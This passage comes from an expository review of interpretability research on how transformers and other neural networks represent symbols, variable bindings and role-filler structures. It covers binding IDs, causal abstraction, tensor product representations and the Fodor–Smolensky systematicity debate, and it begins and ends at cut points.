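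Copying alone is not enough when a problem contains several new symbols. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out their reasoning before answering logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" They kept 100 tokens out of training to use as names in the test. The standard transformer failed if even one name was new. It had learned never to produce such tokens, so it left the name out or wrote a familiar one. With an added copying head and 9,600 different names in training, the network could handle one new name, but it still failed when all the names were new.

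Lazić and colleagues traced part of this failure to the vectors that the network uses to score each possible next token. A token that never appears is never the right answer, so training pushes its vector away from whatever the network computes. Another part of training, called weight decay, shrinks all the vectors a little at every step. Both affect the unseen tokens in nearly the same way, so the differences between their vectors gradually disappear. For training by plain gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues proved that

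distance after a step ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × distance before it,

where the distance is between the vectors of two unseen tokens. Here λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the size of the training step, r is the greatest possible length of the final activation, and p is the highest probability that the network gives to either token on any training example. The vectors move closer together whenever r²p is less than λ, which happens once the network has learned that these tokens do not occur. If λ is 0.001, η is 0.1 and p is practically 0, less than 1% of the original distance remains after 50,000 steps. Many transformers use the same vectors to read tokens as to output them, so two new names end up looking almost identical on the way in as well.

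When Lazić and colleagues froze all the token vectors at their random starting values, which are easy to tell apart, every network generalised to problems made entirely of new names. This is strong evidence that the networks had learned to reason about names in general. The standard networks lacked a distinct code for each new name, and without one even a general rule cannot tell the names apart. But freezing the vectors is impractical for a language model, because such models benefit from learning them.

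The same problem exists in released models, though it is smaller in larger ones. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused. The average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors is 0.78 in the version with one billion parameters, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, and 0.24 in the version with 27 billion, compared with 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest version further on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps if the names were adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps if they were unused tokens. People who use language models rarely encounter such tokens. Yang and colleagues' prompts contained only ordinary English tokens, so their results do not show what the heads would do with an untrained one.

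### Roles and symbol processing

Yang and colleagues describe their findings as a form of symbol processing. In their view, networks do not need the built-in machinery for symbols that Marcus argued for, but Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that abstract reasoning requires symbols of some kind.

The role in Li and Webb's networks counts as an explicit variable when the flip rate is near 100%. It is easy to name and has two values. An experimenter can set it without changing the tokens, and the later layers use the new value correctly for tokens that played no part in calculating the swap. Adding one vector shows what the network would answer under the other rule, and the same vector works for every choice of words. A network that relies on the usual roles of tokens may have no single place to make such a change.

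But the variable is very small, since one yes-or-no quantity is enough to explain the result. The last item of an example has role A exactly when the example follows ABA, so the swap doesn't show whether the label is for the item ("this is an A") or for the whole example ("this is ABA"). The ten-rule experiment tests somewhat more, because some of its patterns have a third role, C.

The roles in Llama 3 are also not completely abstract. When Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads across prompts, outputs with the same role were the most similar, but outputs for the same word were also somewhat similar. The outputs therefore contain traces of the word, whereas a variable's name in a program contains no trace of its value. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

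It is less clear how much of the mechanism carries over to other relations. Wessel also tested one of the models on letter-string puzzles, in which "a b c" changes to "a b d" and the model must change another string the same way. The three stages appeared again, with the same leading heads for induction and retrieval but different ones for abstraction. This makes sense if detecting "the next letter" requires a different comparison from detecting "the same word", while the later stages can work with either result.

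*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found less sharing of representations across tasks. In Llama 3.1 70B, the idea of "next" had no common representation across letter strings and other tasks, and accuracy fell as the experimenters shuffled the alphabet further from its usual order. A program with a general successor rule would need only the new order to solve the shuffled problems. The prompts for the tasks also differed in other ways, which might have hidden a common representation.

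None of these shortcomings is a limit on what transformers can compute. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky and colleagues (2025) designed a programming language for symbolic rules and a way to translate its programs into the weights of a type of transformer. The language can express any computation, but they did not examine whether training would find such weights. The networks that did learn from examples had a much easier job. The ABA task requires one role at a time, and nothing in the prompt changes that role once the example is complete, whereas a program may have to track many variables and reassign them as it runs.

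## Variable assignments in small programs

The ABA task requires a network to track a single role, but a program may have many variables, and the value of one often depends on another. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) tested whether a transformer can learn to handle such programs from examples alone.

Each of their programs has 16 assignments followed by a query. An assignment gives a letter either a digit or the value of an earlier letter. A shorter program of the same kind would be:

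```
d = 2
h = 5
a = 7
b = a
e = d
c = b
g = b
f = c
#f:
```

The last line is a query for the value of f. Since f = c, c = b, b = a and a = 7, the answer is 7, and finding it takes four steps, the most that any training program required. The lines for d, e and h are irrelevant, and g branches off the relevant chain. Wu and colleagues included many long irrelevant chains because a network could otherwise pick the digit at the start of the longest chain. The task tests binding and lookup but probably not rebinding, since no letter receives a value twice in the sample programs they print.

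### A shortcut that survived training

The network had 12 layers and about 38 million weights, and it trained on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy rose in two jumps.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | about 12% | Answer with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56% | Mostly give the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| By 105,400 | over 99.9% | Follow the chain, except for many answers on line 1 |

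The shortcut in the middle phase works because the first line always assigns a digit (there is no earlier letter to copy) and long chains tend to start early. Training runs from six random starting points went through the same phases.

The finished network still uses the line-1 shortcut. Wu and colleagues reran each program with a different digit at the start of the chain, such as a = 4 in place of a = 7. They then copied the residual stream at one token and one layer from the changed run into the original run. If the answer changes from 7 to 4, that token's stream was carrying the digit at that layer. When the answer was on line 1, copying the stream at the final colon after one layer changed the answer more than 80% of the time. One layer is too early for the network to have followed a chain of several steps.

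The shortcut works well only in a narrow range of program lengths. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. When it was on line 2 or later, the network did well on programs of 2 to 25 lines. The near-perfect score on ordinary test programs did not reveal that the network was using two methods, one much more fragile than the other.

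### The residual stream as memory

For other answers, the same experiment showed the digit moving along the chain. In the example, the stream at the right-hand "a" of `b = a` first picks up the 7 from the line above. At `c = b`, an attention head then attends to the line that assigned b and copies the 7. These steps occur in layers 6 to 9, and heads in layer 11 move the result to the final colon. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and the third step, so the network reuses at least some of its components.

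Wu and colleagues compare this to a computer's memory, with the name on the left of a line as the address and the digit as the contents. To check whether the network stores the two separately, they trained sparse linear classifiers on the stream at the right-hand tokens. Ten directions were enough to predict the digit, and 26 others predicted the letter on the left. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for swapping only the name directions. Names and values are therefore close to being separate explicit variables, though the same swaps would always work on an ordinary program's variables.

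The evidence is weaker for long chains. In four-step programs, copying the stream at a single token had little or no effect beyond the second step. Yet the network did well on chains of up to 13 steps if the answer was not on the first two lines. It has only 12 layers, so it cannot follow a 13-step chain at one step per layer. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three other lines, which makes the answer easier to guess.

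Even at the best layer, a linear probe at the end of each line recovered the full table of letters and values only 9% of the time, and the value of a given assigned letter 31% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But the query comes last and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the processing of earlier lines cannot depend on which letter is queried. A simpler explanation is that each binding stays at its own line and no single token's stream holds the whole table. If so, the network does represent the bindings, but a probe at a single token cannot recover them all.

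### Binding tags in language models

This network was trained only on small programs. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for bindings in language models trained on ordinary text. A typical passage states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where Bob lives. To answer "Bangkok", it must link Bob to Thailand rather than France.

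They propose that the model marks Alice and France with one tag and Bob and Thailand with another. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt call the tags binding IDs. A tag contains no information about people or countries, and the model simply adds it to the code for the word:

activation for entity e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k),

activation for attribute a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

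Here f_E and f_A depend only on the word, and the tags b_E and b_A depend only on the pair's number. This avoids the binding problem because the tags record which codes belong together.

The tags themselves are unknown, but the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of the second country over many passages and subtracted the average for the first country. The words average out, which leaves the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the activation for France and subtracting it from the one for Thailand exchanges their tags. In a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, the share of answers that still matched the original passage was:

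| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either pair of tags makes the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both pairs restores the original answers, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors of the same length have almost no effect.

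The tags are largely the same from one task to another. In passages with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to chance (33%), and then added tags calculated from other tasks. The original task's own tags gave 88% accuracy. Tags from a task about fruit gave 80% and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, but tags from short biographies gave only 47%.

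Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and it worked more reliably in larger ones. Varied training data encouraged similar mechanisms in Li and Webb's small networks. The mechanism is not universal, since Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task for which the model binds entities to attributes in a different way. Unlike the symbols Hinton described, which can only be the same or different, the tags vary in how similar they are, and the model confuses pairs whose tags are too similar.

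Later studies revised this account, according to a review by Wu and colleagues. In 2024, Dai and colleagues found that the tags encode order, so they might be better named "first pair" and "second pair". The same year, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found that the bindings inside a model often stayed accurate even when bias or a deliberately misleading prompt made its answers wrong. In such cases, the errors come from how the model uses the bindings.

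### Errors about scenes with several objects

Models that describe images also have to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape, as with a red circle and a blue square. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied Qwen2-VL-7B, which takes both images and text. The model tags each object with its position in the image. When it has to describe the one object that a caption leaves out, attention heads in its middle layers compute that object's position. Later heads use the position to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

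To test this, Assouel and colleagues showed the model four objects and asked for the colour of one, identified by its shape. They swapped this object's position tag with another's in the keys that the retrieval heads search. The model then gave the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases, depending on the pair. The same swap in earlier layers was much less effective.

The model makes more mistakes when objects share colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues found that its position tags were also weaker in these scenes. They replaced the activation at the last token with an average from scenes where the objects were more distinct and the missing object was in the same place.

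| Objects in the scene | Distinct objects | Similar objects | Similar objects, tag replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that weak tags cause some of the errors. The method isn't yet a practical repair, because the experimenters had to know where the missing object was to choose the right average. The study also doesn't explain why similar objects weaken the tags. In a program, giving two variables similar values does not make their addresses less clear.

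### Causal abstraction and the search for a match

Each of these swaps compares a network with a simple program that someone has in mind. Causal abstraction makes this comparison precise. For example, a program that adds two-digit numbers might have a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. For 38 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 63. If the program instead takes its carry from 11 + 12, where the carry is 0, the answer becomes 53.

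A network implements this program, on the usual definition, if some part of its state behaves like the carry. Swapping that part between any two runs must give the answer that the program gives after the corresponding swap:

network's answer (base input, part from source input) = program's answer (base input, variable from source input).

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show where each variable is in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate part of the network's state.

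The part is rarely a set of whole neurons, so researchers have to search for it. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, does this in six steps:

1. Write down a program and choose a variable, such as the carry.
2. Choose a layer of the network and a number of dimensions for the variable.
3. Draw many pairs of inputs, and use the program to calculate the correct answer after each swap.
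4. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's axes. For each pair, swap the chosen dimensions, rotate back and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, to reduce the loss −Σ log p(program's answer), where p is the probability that the network gives to that answer after the swap.
6. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

### Networks that count

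Grant and colleagues used this search on their networks that read a row of tokens and then write a row of the same length. One program for this task keeps a single count, which rises with each token read and falls with each token written, and a variable that records whether the program is reading or writing. Another program counts the tokens in each row separately and stops when the counts are equal.

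The first tests used recurrent networks, which pass one list of numbers, the state, from each token to the next. When the two rows used different tokens, the single-count program fitted best. The networks had developed a count without seeing a number word or a digit. In one network, two neurons followed the count closely, but swapping just those two had the predicted effect only 40% of the time.

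The count is only approximately an explicit variable. Swaps became gradually less accurate as the counts grew larger or further apart, so Grant and colleagues call the variables graded, or symbol-like. People show similar effects of size and distance when they compare numbers. The networks may have had less practice with large counts, since counting a long row also means passing through the small counts.

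Two-layer transformers solved the task by going back over all the tokens so far at each step, in effect adding 1 for every token read and subtracting 1 for every token written, rather than keeping a running count. To test this, an experimenter replaces the whole activation at the latest token, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. If the network stored its count there, its answer would change to match the other sequence, but if it recounts every time, the swap makes no difference. Grant and colleagues also proved that transformers with too few attention layers have to work this way. For the same reason, Othello-GPT cannot pass a finished board from one move to the next. Recurrent networks and transformers both answer correctly, but only the recurrent networks store a count that an experimenter can change once for all later steps.

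When the two rows used the same token, neither program fitted the recurrent networks well. Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with any invertible linear map, which can also stretch the axes and change the angles between them. Accuracy rose above 95% for both programs. This is possible because the single count equals the number read minus the number written, so a linear map can convert one set of variables into the other. The score therefore could not show which program the network was running.

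### When any program matches any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every program for a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that, at every layer, different inputs give different activations and each possible output can be reached from some activation. The program must also fit within the network, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, which is true of texts and digital images.

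A flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Every activation identifies the input that produced it, so after a swap, the combined numbers identify both the base input and the source input. The map can then send each combination to an activation that produces the program's answer. In that case the map computes the answer, and the network contributes only its last few layers.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues also matched a program to networks that did not. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed program has a variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, this program matched untrained Pythia models, whose weights were still random, with 100% accuracy. It also closely matched small trained models that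 could not do the task. With linear maps, accuracy approached 100% only as the model learned the task.

Requiring linear maps may rule out variables that a network uses, but allowing any map makes a perfect match meaningless. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

### Replies and their costs

One reply is to require the match to generalise. Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear maps did well on new sentences when the names had appeared in the maps' training data, but failed when they had not. An ordinary split into training and test examples was therefore not enough to reveal the failure.

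*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops this reply. It accepts that a network implements any program that gives an experimenter the right kind of control over it, however odd the mapping between the two. But it argues that the program explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do with new inputs. For example, a program for deciding whether a price lies between two others should still describe the network when the currency changes from dollars to lira. This fits the way people use explanations, but there is no general rule for how different the new inputs should be. A network might have a real variable that works only for familiar names, and a strict test would reject it.

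Another reply is to allow only linear maps, because the next layer can easily read a weighted sum. This excludes some genuine variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that store the symbol at each position in a sequence at a different order of magnitude, which no linear map can separate. The paper reports no known case in a pretrained language model, though, so the restriction may exclude few variables in practice.

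The more serious problem is that linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from grammar. Suppose one number u in a network's state is −1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", but has no effect on the verb that later layers produce. The verb depends on another number v, and is plural if v is positive. Both subjects are singular, so v is −1 for both. The state can also be described by p = u and q = v − u, which is an invertible linear map. "The man" has p = −1 and q = 0, and "the woman" has p = 1. If we replace the man's p with the woman's and convert back, we get u = 1 and v = q + p = 1, so the verb becomes plural. This makes the subject's gender seem to control the verb, although only the map connects them.

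Sutter and colleagues found such a false variable for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations had failed to find a carry, but adding a linear map in just two dimensions produced swaps with the predicted effect. When they removed those two dimensions from the activation, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it evidently did not depend on them. Removal is a useful extra check for any proposed variable, but a small drop in accuracy is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Restricting the maps to rotations is safer but can still produce false variables, since Sutter and colleagues proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

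The objection is strongest against methods that adjust a map until the swaps give the desired answers. Feng and Steinhardt calculated their tags by averaging activations, and Li and Webb calculated their role vectors the same way. Neither team used the answers that a swap should produce. Wu and colleagues chose the directions that best predicted names and digits. A direction found in any of these ways could still affect the output by accident, but that is much less likely for tags that also work in a different task.

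## Lists and sentences as sums of role and filler pairs

A network that represents a sentence by adding its word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. For example, if "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 3), both sentences are (3, 4) plus the vector for "chase".

A separate vector for every combination of word and role would distinguish the sentences, but nothing would link cats as a subject to cats as an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this complaint about role-specific units. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed computing the vector for each combination from two reusable parts, one for the word (the filler) and one for its role.

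### Binding by multiplication

To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written f ⊗ r. It is a grid with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1). The code for a sentence is the sum of its bound pairs:

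| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Dogs as object | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| **"Cats chase dogs"** | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Dogs as subject | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Cats as object | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| **"Dogs chase cats"** | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

The two sentences now have different codes. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", multiply each row of its code by the subject vector, add up the products and divide by 2, the squared length of the role vector:

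((3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2, (4 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2) = (2, 1), which is cats.

The object vector gives ((3 − 1)/2, (4 + 2)/2) = (1, 3), which is dogs. This step is called unbinding. The two words don't interfere because the role vectors are perpendicular (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0). Unbinding can also be exact when the role vectors aren't perpendicular, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. The verb needs a third role, so the full sentence would need role vectors with at least three numbers. If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, the recovered fillers become less exact.

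With role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the grid would hold the subject and the second the object. Smolensky calls these separate places registers, and notes that most earlier networks for structured data used them. For example, NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of input units for each of seven letters. The role vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) spread each word over the whole grid, much as the 45-degree rotation spread colour and shape over two neurons.

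Adding whole sentences together brings the binding problem back. Smolensky considers the two-letter strings ax, by, bx and ay, with one role for each position. Adding the codes for ax and by gives the same total as adding the codes for bx and ay, whatever the vectors are. A network that stores two clauses at once therefore needs more specific roles, such as "subject of the first clause".

Smolensky designed these codes by hand and thought the learning methods of the time were probably too weak for a network to learn linguistic representations by itself.

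### Fitting the formula to a trained network

McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks now arrive at such codes on their own. Their method is called DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". It first appeared in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), a study of recurrent networks, and has four steps:

1. Take a network with an encoder, which turns an input into a vector E, and a decoder, which produces the answer from E.
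2. Decide on the fillers and roles in each input. For the list Q M Z, the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be first, second and third.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, a matrix W and a constant vector b until W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b is as close as possible to E.
4. Give the formula's output to the decoder in place of E, and count how often the whole answer is correct.

W is included because a network may stretch or rotate its code without changing the structure. It also converts the products to the same number of values as the network's code. In the letter experiments, each filler and each role had 20 numbers. Multiplying every filler number by every role number gives 400 products, which W compressed to the 64 numbers of the network's code.

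The formula would not fit many of the codes that a network could learn. If the roles are positions counted from the left, replacing Q with V in first place must change the code by the same amount whatever letters follow. The fitting in step 3 uses only the network's encodings, not the correct answers. Methods that instead adjust a map until swaps produce the desired outputs can find variables that the network does not use.

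McCoy and colleagues began with ten recurrent networks that reverse lists of one to six letters. All ten were right on every test list. They tried five ways of assigning roles:

| Roles | Role of Z in Q M Z C | Number of roles | Correct answers from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from both ends | third from left, second from right | 21 | at least 99.98% in every network |
| Position from the right | second from right | 6 | nearly as many |
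| Position from the left | third from left | 6 | few |
| Neighbouring letters | between M and C | 729 | fewer than with positions from both ends |
| No positions ("bag of words") | present | 1 | few |

Positions from the right matter most here because the network has to output the last letter first. In networks that copy lists, positions from the left generally fit better. The neighbour scheme has by far the most roles but still fits worse than positions from both ends, so having more parameters does not explain a good fit.

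The result was similar across four architectures and three tasks: copying, reversing, and taking letters alternately from the two ends. With positions counted from both ends, the average was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% for the other. The three combinations with a standard transformer are a weak test, because a standard transformer has a vector for each letter and may never have to combine several pairs in one vector. McCoy and colleagues therefore also built a transformer whose decoder had access to only the first vector. The 97.3% result came from this transformer when it reversed lists.

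The bag-of-words scheme assumes that a network records which letters are present but not their order. It fitted poorly on all three tasks, but much better on networks that sort letters into alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. Networks therefore seem to learn roles when the task requires them. The sorting networks were harder to fit in general, and the best scheme gave only 87.1% for the standard transformer.

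### Language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the activation at the final full stop might serve as one, since the full stop is the first token that can draw on every word. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this activation, then gave the network the formula's output instead. They did this for seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-2 XL.

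For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", both the activations and the formula gave perfect reconstructions. For more complicated sentences, the formula was often more accurate than the model's own activation. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy was 71% with the activation and 96% with the formula. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the full stop holds a noisy version of the sum and that the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, but it means that a high score for the formula can exaggerate how clearly the model itself represents a sentence, because the experimenters calculate the formula from the actual words, which guarantees that it contains the right ones.

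These results also leave open whether a language model uses the information at the full stop, because a different network did the reconstructing. A further experiment avoided this problem by letting GPT-OSS answer for itself. It covered six tasks in four domains:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in the form of syllogisms
- computer code, where the model had to predict the output of a short Python program
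- language, where it had to make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question.

McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations of the problem's tokens at every layer with the formula's output, leaving only those of the fixed instructions and examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from these activations. Its accuracy stayed close to its normal level on all six tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

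In the scheme that fitted best in this experiment, each token's activation included the earlier words as well as its own, and each role named both a word's position and the position of the token where it was stored. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, the activation at "poet" includes "tall" in the role "subject's adjective, as stored at the subject's noun". Simpler schemes, in which each activation includes only its own word, fitted less well.

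The formula describes how the model lays out a problem. Each word contributes a separate term to the sum, so the formula for "7 + −6 × 3" has a term for each number but none for intermediate results such as the product −18. GPT-OSS can still answer correctly, so it must be able to multiply the numbers while it writes the answer, even if it normally starts multiplying earlier.

### Moving "clever"

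If the code really is a sum, an experimenter should be able to take out one term and put in another. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) introduced this kind of edit. To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", set

new activation = activation − W(clever ⊗ subject's adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object's adjective).

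In GPT-OSS, the representations of later tokens also contain information about "clever", so the experimenter has to make a corresponding change to each of them. The model should then answer as if it had read the second sentence.

McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some of the results were:

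| Edit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum (−2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4) | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

The last three results come from the task of putting a sentence into the present tense. Moving a relative clause can also change a verb from singular to plural, and the model made that change.

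Changing only a word's own token worked almost as well when the edit replaced one word with another, but much less well when it moved a word to a new role. A word's identity is therefore fairly local, while its role in the sentence is spread over many tokens, so correcting a role requires finding all of them.

An edit might also work by changing a word's place in the order, without affecting anything like "subject". To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared two moves:

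- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian."

Both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but only the first moves it from the phrase about the subject to the one about the object. If only word order mattered, the edit for either sentence should work on the other. Each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. For some sentences with relative clauses, however, the other sentence's edit worked in up to 61% of cases. GPT-OSS seems to use grammatical roles, but word order can sometimes substitute for them.

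### Unseen combinations

The formula can fit well even if the network does not combine roles and fillers systematically. If the role and filler vectors are long enough, W can act as a lookup table, with an unrelated code for each pair, such as one for C in third place and another for C in fourth.

McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when fitting the formula. They might leave out C in third place, for example, although the network itself had been trained on it. They then tested the formula on lists that contained several of the omitted pairs. If the formula has learned nothing about how to combine the parts of these pairs, the decoder can at best place the letters from familiar pairs correctly and guess the order of the others. With n omitted pairs, that guess is right 1/n! of the time, which is 50% for two pairs and about 17% for three.

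They also tried the test on two networks whose codes they had built themselves. When all the pairs were familiar, the formula fitted both networks. With unseen pairs, it succeeded on the network that used tensor products and failed completely on the one that had a random code for each pair.

On GPT-OSS, the formula did well for every task except arithmetic. A penalty that encouraged it to use fewer dimensions helped in some cases. These are the results with two unseen pairs, from the data used to choose the strength of the penalty:

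| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Running code | 93% | 100% |
| Passive, tense and question tasks | 100% | 100% |

The penalty made a much larger difference for the full stops. In three language models, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without it and 86–90% with it, while guessing would score less than 1%. The formulas without a penalty had presumably learned special cases, even though a systematic description was available. In the letter networks, the formula also generalised well in most cases, but not for the standard transformer that took letters alternately from each end. There is no good evidence of systematic binding for that network or for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

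### What a good fit leaves open

The experimenters choose the roles, and for GPT-OSS they wrote a separate procedure for each task to assign them. In arithmetic, a role records a number's position, whether it is negative and which operators have come before it. The scheme for code has 3,771 roles. Assigning such detailed roles already involves some parsing, before the formula is applied. The number of roles can't fully explain how well a scheme fits, since the best scheme for syllogisms had fewer roles than one that fitted worse. But writing these schemes required already understanding the task. The 2019 method that introduced the edits can learn roles from the data, but a person then still has to work out what they mean.

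A successful scheme may also make distinctions that the network does not. If a network records only positions from the left, a formula with positions from both ends can still fit it perfectly by giving the same vector to all roles with the same position from the left. McCoy and colleagues did not simplify each successful scheme until it stopped working, because they wanted to know whether any tensor product fits, not which one. Several other proposed ways of binding vectors are special cases of their formula, so a good fit cannot distinguish between them either.

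The method also does not explain how a network produces its codes. Most networks have no operation that computes a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow. The formula can predict the effect of changing a word or role, but it does not show which heads or neurons put that information in the code.

### Are the parts really there?

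Long before anyone could try such edits, the philosophers Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) raised a more basic objection in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990. They replied to Smolensky that the parts of a tensor product are not present in it. Anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" also writes "Jack". But the code for "cats chase dogs" above is the grid 3, 1, 4, −2, and the vector for cats, (2, 1), does not appear in it. In a network, only the total is physically there, as the activations of its units. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the parts cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain why thought depends on structure.

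A second argument is that a vector has no unique set of parts. The grid is the sum of cats as subject and dogs as object, but it is also the sum of infinitely many other pairs of grids. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that one could also cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". "Jack" is the right part because of how the rest of the system processes the sentence, and a network can likewise have connections that extract the right vectors. Guarini agrees that the parts are not present in the way that classical symbols are, and thinks this makes Smolensky's theory an alternative to the classical one rather than just a way of implementing it.

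The edits on GPT-OSS support Guarini's answer to the second argument. Any vector can be written as a sum in many ways, but few of those sums predict what the model will do when someone replaces one term with another. The term for "clever" as the subject's adjective comes from a formula fitted to many sentences, and changing it has the predicted effect in new sentences. An edit for a different grammatical role often fails, even when it would move the word to the same place in the order.

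Whether the edits also answer the first argument depends on what counts as a cause. If a cause is something whose change would predictably change the outcome, the part is a cause, and that is the sense that matters for explaining or correcting a model. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that each edit changes the whole activation, and that only the whole activation acts on the next layer. This is true, but it is also true of colour in the rotated two-neuron code, where no single neuron holds it. If this ruled out a variable, whether a network had one would depend on the choice of axes, even though the next layer can undo a rotation with almost no extra computation.

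The edits do not answer a third argument. Fodor and McLaughlin accept that Smolensky could build a network that can represent "a loves b" only if it can also represent "b loves a". But they argue that one could also build a network without this property, whereas a classical system with one ability must have the other. Guarini replies that tensor products guarantee this too, once the network has the vectors for the words and roles. The dispute continued in 1997, when McLaughlin's *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* answered a reply by Smolensky, and Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* argued that Smolensky's solution still did not work.

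Fodor and McLaughlin have a point about networks that learn their codes. GPT-OSS learned from text in which most common words occur in many roles, and nothing in its design forced it to use the same vector for a word in each role. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study of networks that translate sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had only been a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic codes only for the combinations it has seen in training. Their tests on unseen combinations cannot rule this out, because they withheld those combinations from the formula but not from the network.

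## Naming a language model's units with sparse dictionaries or neurons

McCoy and colleagues had to write down a set of roles before they could test whether GPT-OSS used them. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows in advance which variables to look for, so interpretability researchers often divide the model's activations into many units first and then look for a name for each one. From 2023, many of them trained a second network to find these units. In 2026, several groups argued that the model's own neurons were adequate units.

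### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

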